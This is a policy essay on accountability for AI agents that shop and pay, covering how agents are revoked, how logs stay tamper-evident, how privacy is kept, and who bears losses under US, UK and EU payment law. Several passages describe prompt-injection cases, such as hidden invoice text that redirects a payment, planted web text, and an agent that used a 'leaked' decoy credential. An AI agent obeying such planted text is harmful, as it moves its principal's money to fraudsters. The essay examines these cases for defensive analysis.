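Mira may be asleep, ill or unaware that anything is wrong, so other people and companies sometimes need to stop her agent. In Ganesan's proposal for workplace agents, an administrator can revoke an agent's credential, and so can the company's sign-in service when it ends a user's session. The system also revokes the credential automatically if a security check on the agent's hardware and software fails or the record of its actions is broken. A company needs these powers when an employee leaves.

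Each company involved with a consumer's agent should be able to stop the part it is responsible for. The bank can block payments from Mira's account, the hotel can end the agent's access to its website, and the provider can shut down every agent running a faulty version. None of them needs to be able to cancel a flight she has already bought. If Mira dies or loses capacity, her executor or legal representative also needs a way to stop the agent without her password.

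Letting more people revoke an agent's authority creates more opportunities for abuse. A ticket tout could send false revocations to stop other people's agents just as a concert goes on sale. *VERA* therefore requires a signature from the company that made the original delegation. An attacker might also want to block a genuine revocation. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, 2024) lists "malicious subject removal" as a security risk, in which someone removes a person from the set of people a company receives signals about.

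Automatic revocation can also cut off legitimate agents. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested a system that leaves fake credentials where a hostile agent might find them and cuts off any agent that uses one. The system stopped hostile agents, but it also cut off a legitimate agent that already had the correct key and chose the "leaked" one instead. Pausing that agent made sense because its behaviour was suspicious, but its owner would have needed a way to restore its access.

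Restoring access can take longer than removing it. Microsoft aims to cut off a user within 15 minutes after their account is disabled, but when an administrator re-enables the account, the user typically waits 35 to 40 minutes for email. An ordinary customer may wait much longer, as did Alida, the retiree whose bank closed her account.

A company that suspects a problem should therefore usually suspend the agent before permanently revoking its authority. Looker and colleagues' status lists can mark a token as suspended rather than invalid. The company should also tell Mira what it has blocked and why, and give her a quick way to reach a person who can reverse the decision. If she needs a new mandate, it should cover only the €500 she has left, because a fresh limit of €800 would let her agent spend €1,100 in total on the trip.

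## Records of who authorised what, and their cost to privacy

When Mira asks for her money back, she and the hotel may disagree about what happened. To settle the dispute, somebody has to establish what she told her agent, which mandate was in force, what the agent saw and did, and what the hotel accepted. No single company has all of this evidence, and some that hold part of it would be better off without it.

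| What has to be established | Main evidence | Who has it | Why they might withhold or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Mira asked for | Her conversation with the agent | The provider, and Mira if the app keeps her history | The provider may owe her money if the agent misunderstood |
| Which mandate was in force | The signed mandate and any revocation | The agent, the wallet and the hotel | A wallet that overlooked a revocation may prefer to lose the record of it |
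| What the agent saw and did | The agent's log and the hotel's website records | The provider and the hotel | The provider could hide a mistake, and the hotel could hide a misleading page |
| What the hotel accepted | The signed booking and the receipts | The agent, the hotel and the payment companies | A hotel that has overbooked may want to deny the booking |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lists who can produce the signed documents in a dispute. The payment mandate and its receipt can come from the agent, wallet, card network or payment processor. Only the agent and the hotel can supply the checkout mandate and its receipt, which cover the terms of the sale. If neither produces them, Mira's bank can confirm how much she paid but not what she was buying. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how to retrieve them, so her wallet should save its own copy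 of them all at the time of purchase.

### Logs that reveal changes

Whoever runs a computer can usually edit its logs. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible by including in each entry a hash of the one before. Racioppi calculates the hash of entry number i like this:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of the entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. If the provider later changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one that went into entry 6. Each of Racioppi's entries records the request, the exact version of the mandate, the decision and the result of every test. If a principal later approves something the system refused, the system adds a new entry without changing the old one.

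The provider could still change entry 5 and recalculate every hash after it. Racioppi therefore proposes having an outside service timestamp a summary of the log at regular intervals. Under EU law, timestamps from qualified services carry a presumption of integrity, which would help in court. But the provider could still alter anything it had recorded since the last timestamp.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested each layer of protection by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries in ten places. The chain of hashes exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that deletions from the end of its log also went unnoticed, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. The gap is worse than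 a 90% success rate suggests, since a provider hiding a mistake its agent has just made would change the latest entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues sealed log entries in batches of 100, which exposed all ten edits and deletions. Only an outside copy exposed a fork, in which the provider keeps two versions of the log and shows a different one to each side. For that copy, the researchers published a hash of each batch on a blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The two sides don't need a blockchain if they can agree in advance on someone to keep the copy.

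Racioppi aims for record-keeping to add no more than 5% to the time an action typically takes, and measurements of other systems suggest that this is realistic. A typical entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system took 48 microseconds and occupied 512 bytes. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 22 microseconds per entry, compared with 0.24 for an unprotected log. These delays hardly matter because a language model usually needs seconds for each step.

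A log can't reveal an action that was never recorded in it, however well it protects its entries. Racioppi addresses this by having services refuse any connection that doesn't come through his checking program. A company can set this up for its own systems, but a hotel that takes bookings from any web browser is unlikely to turn away an agent that bypassed the program.

### Receipts from the other side

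An agent's log comes from the party whose conduct is in question. Under the scheme in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the hotel would sign a receipt for each request it receives. The agent's access token contains Mira's public key, and the token issuer's signature stops the agent from substituting a different key. The hotel encrypts the receipt with Mira's key and publishes it in a public log, where only she can read it.

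Such a receipt can settle questions that the agent's log can't. If Mira's agent tried to cancel a room, for instance, its log may show that it sent the message but not that the hotel received it. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) therefore requires a receipt signed by the recipient as proof that a message arrived.

Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue these receipts. A hotel that colluded with the provider could also sign a false one. Because his receipts contain only hashes of the request and the reply, Mira would need the original messages to show what they contained.

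The records also have to refer to the same deal. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes how one log can contain a check on an early offer while another contains the acceptance of revised terms, with nothing to connect the two. The booking hash in both AP2 mandates prevents this.

### A disputed room in Lisbon

Suppose Mira asks her agent to book a hotel room for up to €370 that she can cancel. The agent books one while she is at work. The next day she tries to cancel, but the hotel refuses to refund her. She replies that its website promised free cancellation.

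| Time | Event | Record | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Mira asks for a room she can cancel | The provider's copy of the conversation | What she typed, if the provider hasn't changed it |
| 9:02 | She approves an open mandate for a room in Lisbon up to €370, which doesn't mention cancellation | The signed open mandate | That her key, or the provider's, approved these limits |
| 14:10 | The agent reads the hotel's page and notes "free cancellation" | The agent's log | That the agent reported seeing this |
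| 14:12 | The hotel signs a non-refundable booking for €370 | The signed booking | That the hotel committed to these terms |
| 14:13 | The agent signs closed mandates for the booking | The closed mandates | That the agent's key accepted exactly these terms |
| 14:14 | The payment goes through | The signed receipts | That the hotel accepted the booking and the processor accepted the payment |

An investigator following AP2's rules would verify both mandates, recalculate the hash of the booking and confirm that each receipt matches its mandate. If everything matches, the hotel has strong evidence that the agent accepted a non-refundable room within Mira's limits. But the conversation shows that she wanted something else. The agent left her condition out of the mandate, she approved the mandate without noticing, and the agent then accepted the wrong terms. These checks don't settle who should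 pay for the mistake.

Mira's claim about the website is much harder to prove, because only her agent's log supports it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent's own record in the weakest class of evidence. A copy of the page captured by an independent witness would be stronger evidence, since it could prove what the hotel displayed at 14:10.

They also assessed the websites of four large merchants, including a resort and a hotel. For every term that the sites stated clearly enough to settle, the evidence was the agent's own record, and no merchant signed an offer before the agent had to decide. The assessment stopped before checkout, so a completed purchase might have left better evidence. It was also a small pilot, with one visit per merchant and an AI assistant rating the results.

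The sites were sometimes inconsistent. The hotel's site showed a mandatory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the dates in the test. Mira's agent could therefore have recorded the cancellation terms correctly from one page while the hotel signed different terms for her dates. Better logs also can't supply information that the shop never published. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues ran automated checks on 330 online stores, they could work out the total price at only 18.

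### What the records can't prove

Even complete records wouldn't show whether Mira understood the mandate. A saved copy of the screen would show what she was shown, but not whether she realised that the agent could book a non-refundable room unless the mandate included a condition about cancellation.

It is also hard to establish why the model chose that hotel. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their log, partly because it varies between models and can contain private information. Including it would help only a little, because a model's explanation can omit what influenced its choice.

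The pages the agent read may be a better clue, and the log identifies each by its hash. If one contained planted text, the provider could repeat the task many times with and without that page and see how often the choice changed. That would be good evidence of how the text tends to affect the choice, though it couldn't prove that the text caused this particular booking.

### Details that travel with a payment

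The travel rule already requires financial firms to send details of the payer and payee along with a transfer to another firm, so that investigators can see who sent money to whom. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) revised its standard for this in June 2025. FATF (2025) describes a standard set of details, including name, address and date of birth, for cross-border peer-to-peer payments above $1,000 or €1,000. Countries have until the end of 2030 to implement the changes.

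The details can also help to prevent losses. CGAP, which works on access to finance, says the payee's bank should use them to detect misdirected payments. This could protect Mira if planted text caused her agent to send a large transfer to a thief's account under the hotel's name.

Her €370 card payment would be exempt from the full travel rule, however, as card purchases of goods and services generally are. Even the full rule would record who paid whom but not what the payer wanted or authorised, which matters most in her dispute. FATF treats a payment as starting with the financial institution that receives the customer's instruction, and by then the agent has already chosen the room.

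Countries have been slow to apply the travel rule in its newest area, cryptocurrency firms, to which FATF extended it in 2019. FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed laws to apply it, up from 85 of 117 (73%) a year earlier, though part of that rise comes from fewer jurisdictions answering the survey. Of the 91 with a law, 55 had not yet issued any findings or taken any supervisory or enforcement action over compliance. These figures count laws and enforcement, so they don't show how many transfers carry correct details. A common record for agents would need more information than the travel rule does, and there is little reason to expect countries to adopt and enforce it faster.

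### What a full record reveals about Mira

Mira's conversation with her agent is the best evidence of what she asked for, but it may contain things she would never tell a hotel. If she had told the agent that she was going to Lisbon for medical treatment, a dispute over €370 could expose her health problems.

If a person's agent shows the same identifier to a hotel, a pharmacy and a bookshop, those businesses can combine their records of her purchases, even if none of them knows her name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that the traceability needed for audits also makes it possible to build detailed profiles of people across services.

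Several designs try to protect the contents of logs. Racioppi replaces sensitive details with hashes, which the principal can later match to the originals. A hash alone doesn't protect easily guessed details well, because anyone can calculate the hashes of all the likely values and look for a match. In AP2, payment companies receive a hash of the booking, so the hotel must use a type of signature that includes a random element. This makes it impractical to guess the booking from its hash.

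Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But all the keys in a batch derive from one batch key, and a court that ordered the operator to hand over the batch key could read the whole batch.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the hashes and decisions, so the chain still passes its checks. The log can then prove that the agent made a booking and that the system allowed it, but nobody can recover the private details. The provider should therefore keep the contents at least until the deadline for disputing a payment passes.

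### Three ways to reveal less

**Separate identifiers.** Mira's wallet could give her agent a different identifier for each shop. The hotel would recognise her agent when it returned, but couldn't use the identifier to match her with a customer of the pharmacy. The protection disappears if she gives both the same email address or card number. Separate identifiers also help dishonest customers, because an agent that one shop has banned looks new to the next. An investigator would need help from whoever issued the identifiers in order to link them.

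**Proving a single fact.** A wine shop needs to know that Mira is over 18, but not her name or date of birth. With selective disclosure, her bank hashes each fact about her together with some random text, then signs the list of hashes. Her wallet reveals only that she is over 18 and the random text for that fact. The shop hashes the two together and checks that the result is on the signed list.

If she uses the same signed list at two shops, the shops can still recognise it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving she has a valid credential without showing it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes such methods as promising but hard to combine with existing identity standards and regulations.

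Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records what a user has authorised. Mastercard is adding selective disclosure to it and promises that shops and banks will see only the details they need to check for fraud or resolve a dispute. However, a shop that learned only a customer's age would not know whom to pursue if something went wrong. The customer could reveal more later, but would have little reason to reveal a fact that would hurt their case.

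**Identity held by someone else.** A third party can keep Mira's name and disclose it only on a legal order. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system of this kind, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The system divides the information between two government agencies. The Ministry of Public Security knows a person's identity but not which agents are theirs. The State Information Center can link an agent to a coded reference but doesn't know whose reference it is. Shops and providers see neither the identity nor the link, and an investigator has to compel both agencies to disclose what they hold to find out who is behind an agent.

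This protects people much better from companies than from the state. He and colleagues, whose institutions include the State Information Center, concede that the separation is institutional and that a government able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. They published before the launch and give no data on how the system works in practice. The person identified could also be someone who registered an agent for a criminal. And a hotel with a €370 complaint may find that getting a legal order costs more than the amount in dispute.

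The system's designers also have to decide whether an agent leaves a traceable signature once per session, on every request or on every message. More frequent signatures make it easier to prove which agent took an action, but also let a service track that agent more closely. China's system signs individual requests, but only for services that require accountability.

For ordinary purchases, Mira's bank could hold her identity instead. Each shop would receive a different identifier, and the bank would identify her if a court ordered it or she agreed to it during a dispute. That would be quicker and cheaper than going through two government agencies. Her bank would still know every shop she used, as it largely does already when she pays by card.

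## Who bears the loss when an agent errs or is deceived

The records of Mira's disputed hotel room show that her agent left out her condition about cancellation, but they don't decide who should pay for that. The answer comes from payment law, from her contract with her bank and from the law on whether software can bind her to a booking. It also depends on what went wrong. Four cases turn out very differently:

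- **Theft:** a stranger steals the credential that Mira's agent uses and buys a €400 phone.
- **Excess:** the agent pays €600 for a room, although her mandate allows €500 per payment.
- **Error:** the agent stays within her limits but books the wrong weekend.
- **Deception:** a fraudster posing as the hotel gets the agent to pay €370 into the wrong account.

### American bank accounts

Regulation E, a US rule, limits what a consumer can lose to unauthorised transfers. It defines these as transfers that someone other than the customer starts "without actual authority" and that bring the customer no benefit (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021).

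The bank bears most of the loss from theft. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft can lose at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer on her statement within 60 days, she can also lose whatever the thief takes after that, if an earlier report would have prevented it. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card, and the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

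When a helper does more than the customer allowed, the customer usually bears the loss. The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave a card, password or other means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this exclusion to helpers who exceed their permission. If Mira lends a colleague her card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, she bears the whole loss.

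It is less clear whether the exception covers an AI agent, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the agent is only Mira's tool, so she made the transfer herself, or that the provider is the person she gave access to. Either argument would leave her with the loss. She would have a better case if the bank had issued the agent a token limited to €500 and then let a €600 payment through, because the bank would have failed to enforce its own limit.

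Banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers, and the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that they could unintentionally end up covering agents' mistakes. That seems unlikely for most mistakes, because a bank that sends a hotel the €370 an agent requested has carried out the instruction correctly, even if the agent booked the wrong weekend.

Deception is the hardest case because a hijacked agent resembles both a scam and a break-in. If a con artist persuades Mira to send him money, Regulation E gives her no refund, because she started the transfer herself. If a criminal breaks into her computer and sends the money, the transfer is unauthorised. When a fraudster hijacks her agent with hidden text, Mira chose the agent and gave it access, but she gave the fraudster nothing, and his text determined which account the agent paid.

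The loss seems more like a break-in when planted text takes control of the agent, and more like a con when the agent believes a convincing fake website. Regulators haven't chosen between these comparisons. Chargeflow (2026), which sells payment-dispute software, notes that they have yet to apply the test of authority to AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' lobby group, agrees that the law here is uncertain in its *Agentic AI Payments*, which followed a symposium in autumn 2025.

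Companies have much less protection. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, a company and its bank can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody there authorised it, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The company can avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not gain access through its staff or systems, which would be hard if the thief stole the credential from the company's agent.

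### Credit cards and chargebacks

A separate rule for American credit cards, Regulation Z, also caps the customer's loss from unauthorised use at $50, but a payment counts as authorised if the person using the card had apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot a card to buy fuel for its executives' flights, and he also charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights. The court made the company pay because he appeared to the fuel sellers to be entitled to use the card. A principal could likewise have to pay when an AI agent exceeds a limit that the seller doesn't know about.

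Cards offer better protection against deception. A customer can dispute a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as agreed, whether the seller fooled her or her software. If the agent paid a fake hotel by credit card, Mira could probably get her money back. She would have no such claim if the agent booked a real hotel for the wrong weekend, since the hotel is ready to provide the room the agent booked.

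Visa and Mastercard also have their own dispute procedure, the chargeback, which covers debit cards too. The customer's bank takes the money back from the shop's bank, which normally recovers it from the shop. If the shop has vanished, its bank bears the loss, which gives it a reason to be more careful about which shops it accepts.

Citi's *Agentic Commerce A New Chapter for Instant Payments* cites a projection that chargebacks will reach $42 billion by 2028, much of it from customers disputing purchases they had authorised. Citi expects most of those disputes to disappear once agents act on a verifiable record of what the customer wanted. A good record would disprove a customer's false claim not to have ordered something. But Mira could also lose her dispute, even though her complaint is honest, because the signed mandate omits the condition she gave her agent.

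An agent can also weaken card protection by changing who pays whom. If the provider pays the hotel with its own card and then charges Mira, the provider is the hotel's customer. The provider may be able to dispute its payment to the hotel, but Mira's bank sees only a charge from a company that delivered the service it promised.

### The British invoice

In Britain, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The payer can consent in advance and doesn't have to approve each payment separately. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though it can make the customer bear the first £35 when someone has used a stolen card or password. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose the full amount, unless the bank skipped a required security check.

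Sharing a password with an agent has different consequences in the US and Britain. In the US, giving somebody access affects who bears the loss, but carelessness doesn't. In Britain, giving an agent access doesn't make every later payment authorised, but a bank might call it gross negligence.

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, tests payment rules on an imaginary small business. The business uses an agent to pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The owner hasn't clicked on anything or approved the payment.

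The bank can argue that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. The owner can reply that he consented to paying his suppliers, not anyone who slipped an account number into a document. RUSI points out that permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay, and that the rules don't settle which of these a customer gives when setting up an agent. A mandate that listed the permitted accounts would help the owner a great deal, because he could show that he never consented to paying this one.

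If the payment counts as authorised, the owner can try to claim under a different scheme. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The scheme covers up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, and the customer may have to bear the first £100.

But the scheme applies when a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and here he deceived a program. English criminal law addressed a similar problem in the Fraud Act 2006, which allows a person to be convicted of fraud for submitting a false statement to a machine. The reimbursement scheme has no such provision. The owner's claim could therefore fail under both sets of rules, under one because the payment was authorised and under the other because the fraudster deceived a program.

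Leaving that gap open would make little sense. The scheme gives both banks a reason to stop fraudsters, and that reason is just as good when the fraudster targets software. This is especially true for the receiving bank, which opened the fraudster's account.

### The rules in the EU

The second Payment Services Directive still governs payments in the EU. As in Britain, banks refund unauthorised payments, but customers may have to bear the first €50 of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. Customers have no general right to a refund if a fraudster persuades them to authorise a payment.

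In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation that will go somewhat further, though it will apply only after a long transition period. Under the deal, banks must refund customers who pay a fraudster posing as their bank, and banks that lack proper fraud controls become liable for losses. Online platforms that knowingly leave fraudulent content up may have to compensate banks. None of these rules clearly covers a fraudster who poses as a hotel to deceive an agent.

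Mira already has some practical protection. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer and warn the payer if the names differ. But an agent that receives the warning may continue anyway, so her wallet should stop the payment and ask her.

The table gives the likely result for a consumer who reports the problem promptly and wasn't grossly negligent.

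| Case | US bank account | US credit card | UK bank transfer | EU bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Bank, above $50 | Card issuer, above $50 | Bank, above £35 | Bank, above €50 |
| Excess | Customer, if she gave the agent her login | Customer, if the agent appeared to have authority | Unsettled: it depends on what she consented to | Unsettled: it depends on what she consented to |
| Error | Customer | Customer, unless the shop fails to deliver what it sold | Customer | Customer |
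| Deception | Unsettled | Usually the fraudster's bank, through a chargeback | Unsettled: neither refund scheme clearly applies | Customer, unless the payment counts as unauthorised |

A customer who bears the loss from an error may still be able to cancel the purchase. EU consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days, for example, but that right doesn't cover hotel bookings for specific dates.

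### What American banks put in their terms

In the autumn of 2026, American banks tried to settle by contract who bears the loss, while many of them were also blocking agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms, effective 24 November, that allow the bank to treat a request from an outside AI tool as if it came directly from the customer, and to restrict or block particular tools.

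*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the main provision of the bank's new section 15, under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", the customer. The bank doesn't monitor what agents do, even when someone has manipulated them through prompt injection. Customers must withdraw an agent's authority themselves, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible for what the agent does until the bank receives notice. The section defines an agent so broadly that it could include a simple bookkeeping script.

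Much of this extends Wells Fargo's existing rules for human delegates. Its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), the version in force from May, made customers responsible for everything their human delegates did, including transactions that the customer "did not want or intend". But human delegates have their own usernames, and the bank offers tools to limit what each can do. An agent that logs in with the customer's password has no username of its own and no such limits, so the customer takes on a similar responsibility with far less control. Section 15 lets the bank require customers to register their agents, which could eventually narrow the difference.

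Citi changed its terms in the same month. Once a customer gives an agent access, Citi treats everything the agent does as her own act and holds her responsible even if somebody hacks it, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). The article also lists JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens among the banks with new terms. But *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in or make transactions. Citi's clause therefore mainly affects customers who break that rule, perhaps without knowing about it.

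These clauses are weaker than they look, at least for consumers. Wells Fargo's liability provisions apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", and American law doesn't let a consumer sign away her rights under Regulation E. How much the terms change therefore differs from case to case:

- For **theft**, they should change very little. A thief who steals Mira's login from the provider is not someone to whom she gave access, so the $50 limit should still protect her if she reports the theft promptly. Citi's clause on hacked agents is most doubtful here.
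- For **excess**, they mostly repeat the law, which already holds a customer responsible for a helper until she notifies the bank. The duty to keep evidence is new, but it can't relieve the bank of having to prove that a consumer authorised a transfer.
- For **error**, they again add little, because the customer would usually bear the loss anyway.
- For **deception**, they give the bank an argument on a point that the law leaves open. But if a regulator or court decides that a hijacked agent's payment is unauthorised, the clause can't override that decision.

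Businesses have less protection than consumers. Regulation E doesn't cover them, and Wells Fargo's agreement excludes business accounts from its consumer liability limits.

The terms may still discourage consumers from claiming. Someone who reads "AT YOUR OWN RISK" in capitals could easily conclude that a refund is impossible. The May agreement also sent most disputes to private arbitration and ruled out class actions. Neither clause appears in the bank's list of changes for November. If they still apply, few of these disputes will reach a judge who could set a precedent.

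### How regulators have responded

On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair. American regulators had mostly left the subject alone until then. Federal banking agencies kept agents out of their AI guidance that year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the uncertainty to end in litigation.

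Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans to go further. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) describes a framework that would cover agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability together. Combining them is sensible because nobody can say whether an agent exceeded its authority without a reliable record of what that authority was.

### Whether the booking binds Mira

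Even after her bank refunds a payment, Mira may still owe the hotel €370, so it matters whether the booking is valid.

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. So Mira can't get out of a booking just because she was asleep when her agent made it.

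Under section 10 of the same Act, Mira can cancel the effect of a transmission error if the two sides agreed on a procedure for catching such errors and the hotel skipped a check that would have caught it. The section also lets a person undo a slip she makes while dealing with a machine, such as ordering ten rooms instead of one, if the machine gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the slip promptly, return anything she received and not have benefited from it. This second rule covers only mistakes that people make. When Mira's agent picks the wrong weekend, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely lets one side out of a contract if the other had no reason to notice the error.

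That law is awkward to apply when programs trade with each other. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. Because the programs had no knowledge of their own, the court asked what the programmer of the winning side's software had known or believed. He hadn't written it to exploit a mistake, and the court held that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades.

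That approach worked because the software always followed rules that one man had written. Nobody writes rules for how a language model will respond to a particular hotel's prices, so a court would have to examine what the provider or the user knew. In most cases, neither would have known anything about the booking.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that.

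Under this test, a hotel couldn't keep €37,000 for a €370 room, because it would be obvious that Mira hadn't expected to pay that. It would also struggle to enforce a €600 booking if her agent had shown it a mandate for €500. But it could probably enforce a booking for the wrong weekend, which looks like any other booking. Principals therefore benefit from showing their limits to counterparties, and a hotel bears the loss only when it could have noticed the problem. The test is part of a model law, though, which has no effect until a country enacts it.

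### When the shop's software makes the mistake

The rule that users answer for their software also protects customers, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page where Air Canada explained that it didn't give the discount after travel.

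Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have checked that page. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

This was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning could help Mira if the hotel's website offered free cancellation on one page and ruled it out on another. The hotel might reply that an agent can read the whole site in seconds, so it should be expected to check more than a grieving passenger would. If courts accepted that argument, businesses could make customers who use better software bear the losses caused by the businesses' own confusing websites. It would be fairer to ask whether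 the hotel could have made its terms consistent, which is usually cheap.

### Who should pay

A loss should ideally fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent payment in 10,000 goes to a fraudster and the average loss is €370. A better filter for planted text would halve the fraud, which saves

€370 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) = €0.0185

or nearly two cents per payment. If the filter costs one cent per payment, it is worth buying. But if customers bear the losses, a provider that buys the filter spends a cent and saves nothing, except perhaps its reputation.

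**The customer** can set a tight budget, read the mandate and report problems quickly. It makes sense for her to bear a small part of most losses, so that she has a reason to do these things. But she can't see text hidden in an invoice or test the model, and a loss that a bank would barely notice could cost her a month's rent. The new bank terms make her bear almost all of the loss, even though she is the party least able to prevent or absorb it.

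**The bank** can check the payee's name and hold an unusual transfer. But it may see what an agent spent and not what the customer allowed, as speakers discussed at a bankers' conference in November (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). It would be harsh to make the bank pay when an agent exceeds a limit that nobody showed the bank.

Who bears the loss changes if the bank holds the mandate. Citi points to payment systems in India, Hong Kong, Australia and Brazil that let customers authorise exactly how much and how often a third party may charge them, and cancel that permission in their banking app. If a bank held such a mandate for Mira's agent and paid €600 anyway, it should bear the amount above the limit, just as Barclays had to answer for paying cheques with one signature instead of two.

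Shops already bear many losses through chargebacks, and they can prevent some errors by signing clear terms. But they have little control over whether an agent understands its principal. If they always had to pay for such misunderstandings, they would have good reason to turn agents away.

**The provider** is usually best placed to prevent errors and deception, because one improvement to the agent protects all its users. Card networks already impose some rules on providers. Visa requires them to register and to verify and authenticate the user's instruction, according to Goodwin. But these rules cover only payments on the card networks, and customers can't easily enforce them because they are agreements between companies.

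One objection is that liability would make providers too cautious, and their agents might ask for approval before every payment. These requests would also shift responsibility to customers. Bank of America wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. That would stop some fraud, but a customer who approved a fraudster's invoice would find it much harder to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

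European law already has a reasonable compromise for the licensed companies that start payments from customers' bank accounts. If one of them starts an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer straight away, so the customer doesn't have to find out which part of the system failed. The bank then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault. These companies must carry insurance or a similar guarantee so that they can pay such claims.

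Extending this to AI providers would deal well with theft and excess. For deception, it would work best alongside the British scheme, under which the fraudster's bank also pays. Errors are harder to cover, because few people would want a scheme that refunds every disappointing hotel stay. Providers could be liable when an agent contradicts a recorded instruction, as Mira's did over cancellation, but not when it makes a poor choice that the user had left to it.

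Industry groups would rather agree on rules themselves. The Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards published a report on liability and authority in May, and BriefGlance's *Financial AI's New Rules* (2026) describes the aim as settling who is accountable before regulators intervene. Banks and providers know the systems best, but customers aren't part of the discussions, and the autumn's terms show what can happen when one side writes the rules.

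Compulsory insurance would also have to cover many losses at once. Car insurers can predict roughly how many of their drivers will crash, because one driver's mistake doesn't cause another's. But one faulty update could lead thousands of agents to pay the same fraudster on the same afternoon. An insurer could cap what it pays for a single faulty version, but somebody else would then have to cover the rest. Spending limits that the model can't override would make agents easier to insure, because they would limit the size of each claim.

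## Where the comparison with finance fails

Banks trace payments so that somebody can find the sender and act on a crime or a mistake. Most proposals for AI agents copy this approach. It works in finance because four things are usually true:

- A verified customer's payments are ones that the customer, or the person the customer represents, wanted to make.
- The customer has something to lose and fears punishment.
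- Large sums have to pass through a licensed company at some point.
- The harm is an amount of money, so somebody can pay it back.

All four are less reliable for agents. Providers may also profit from steering their own customers, which a payment record can't reveal.

### A verified agent that does what a stranger wants

When the hotel in Lisbon checks Mira's agent, it learns that the agent is hers and then assumes that she wants the booking. Experiments on shopping agents show that a seller can easily get an agent to choose something its user doesn't want.

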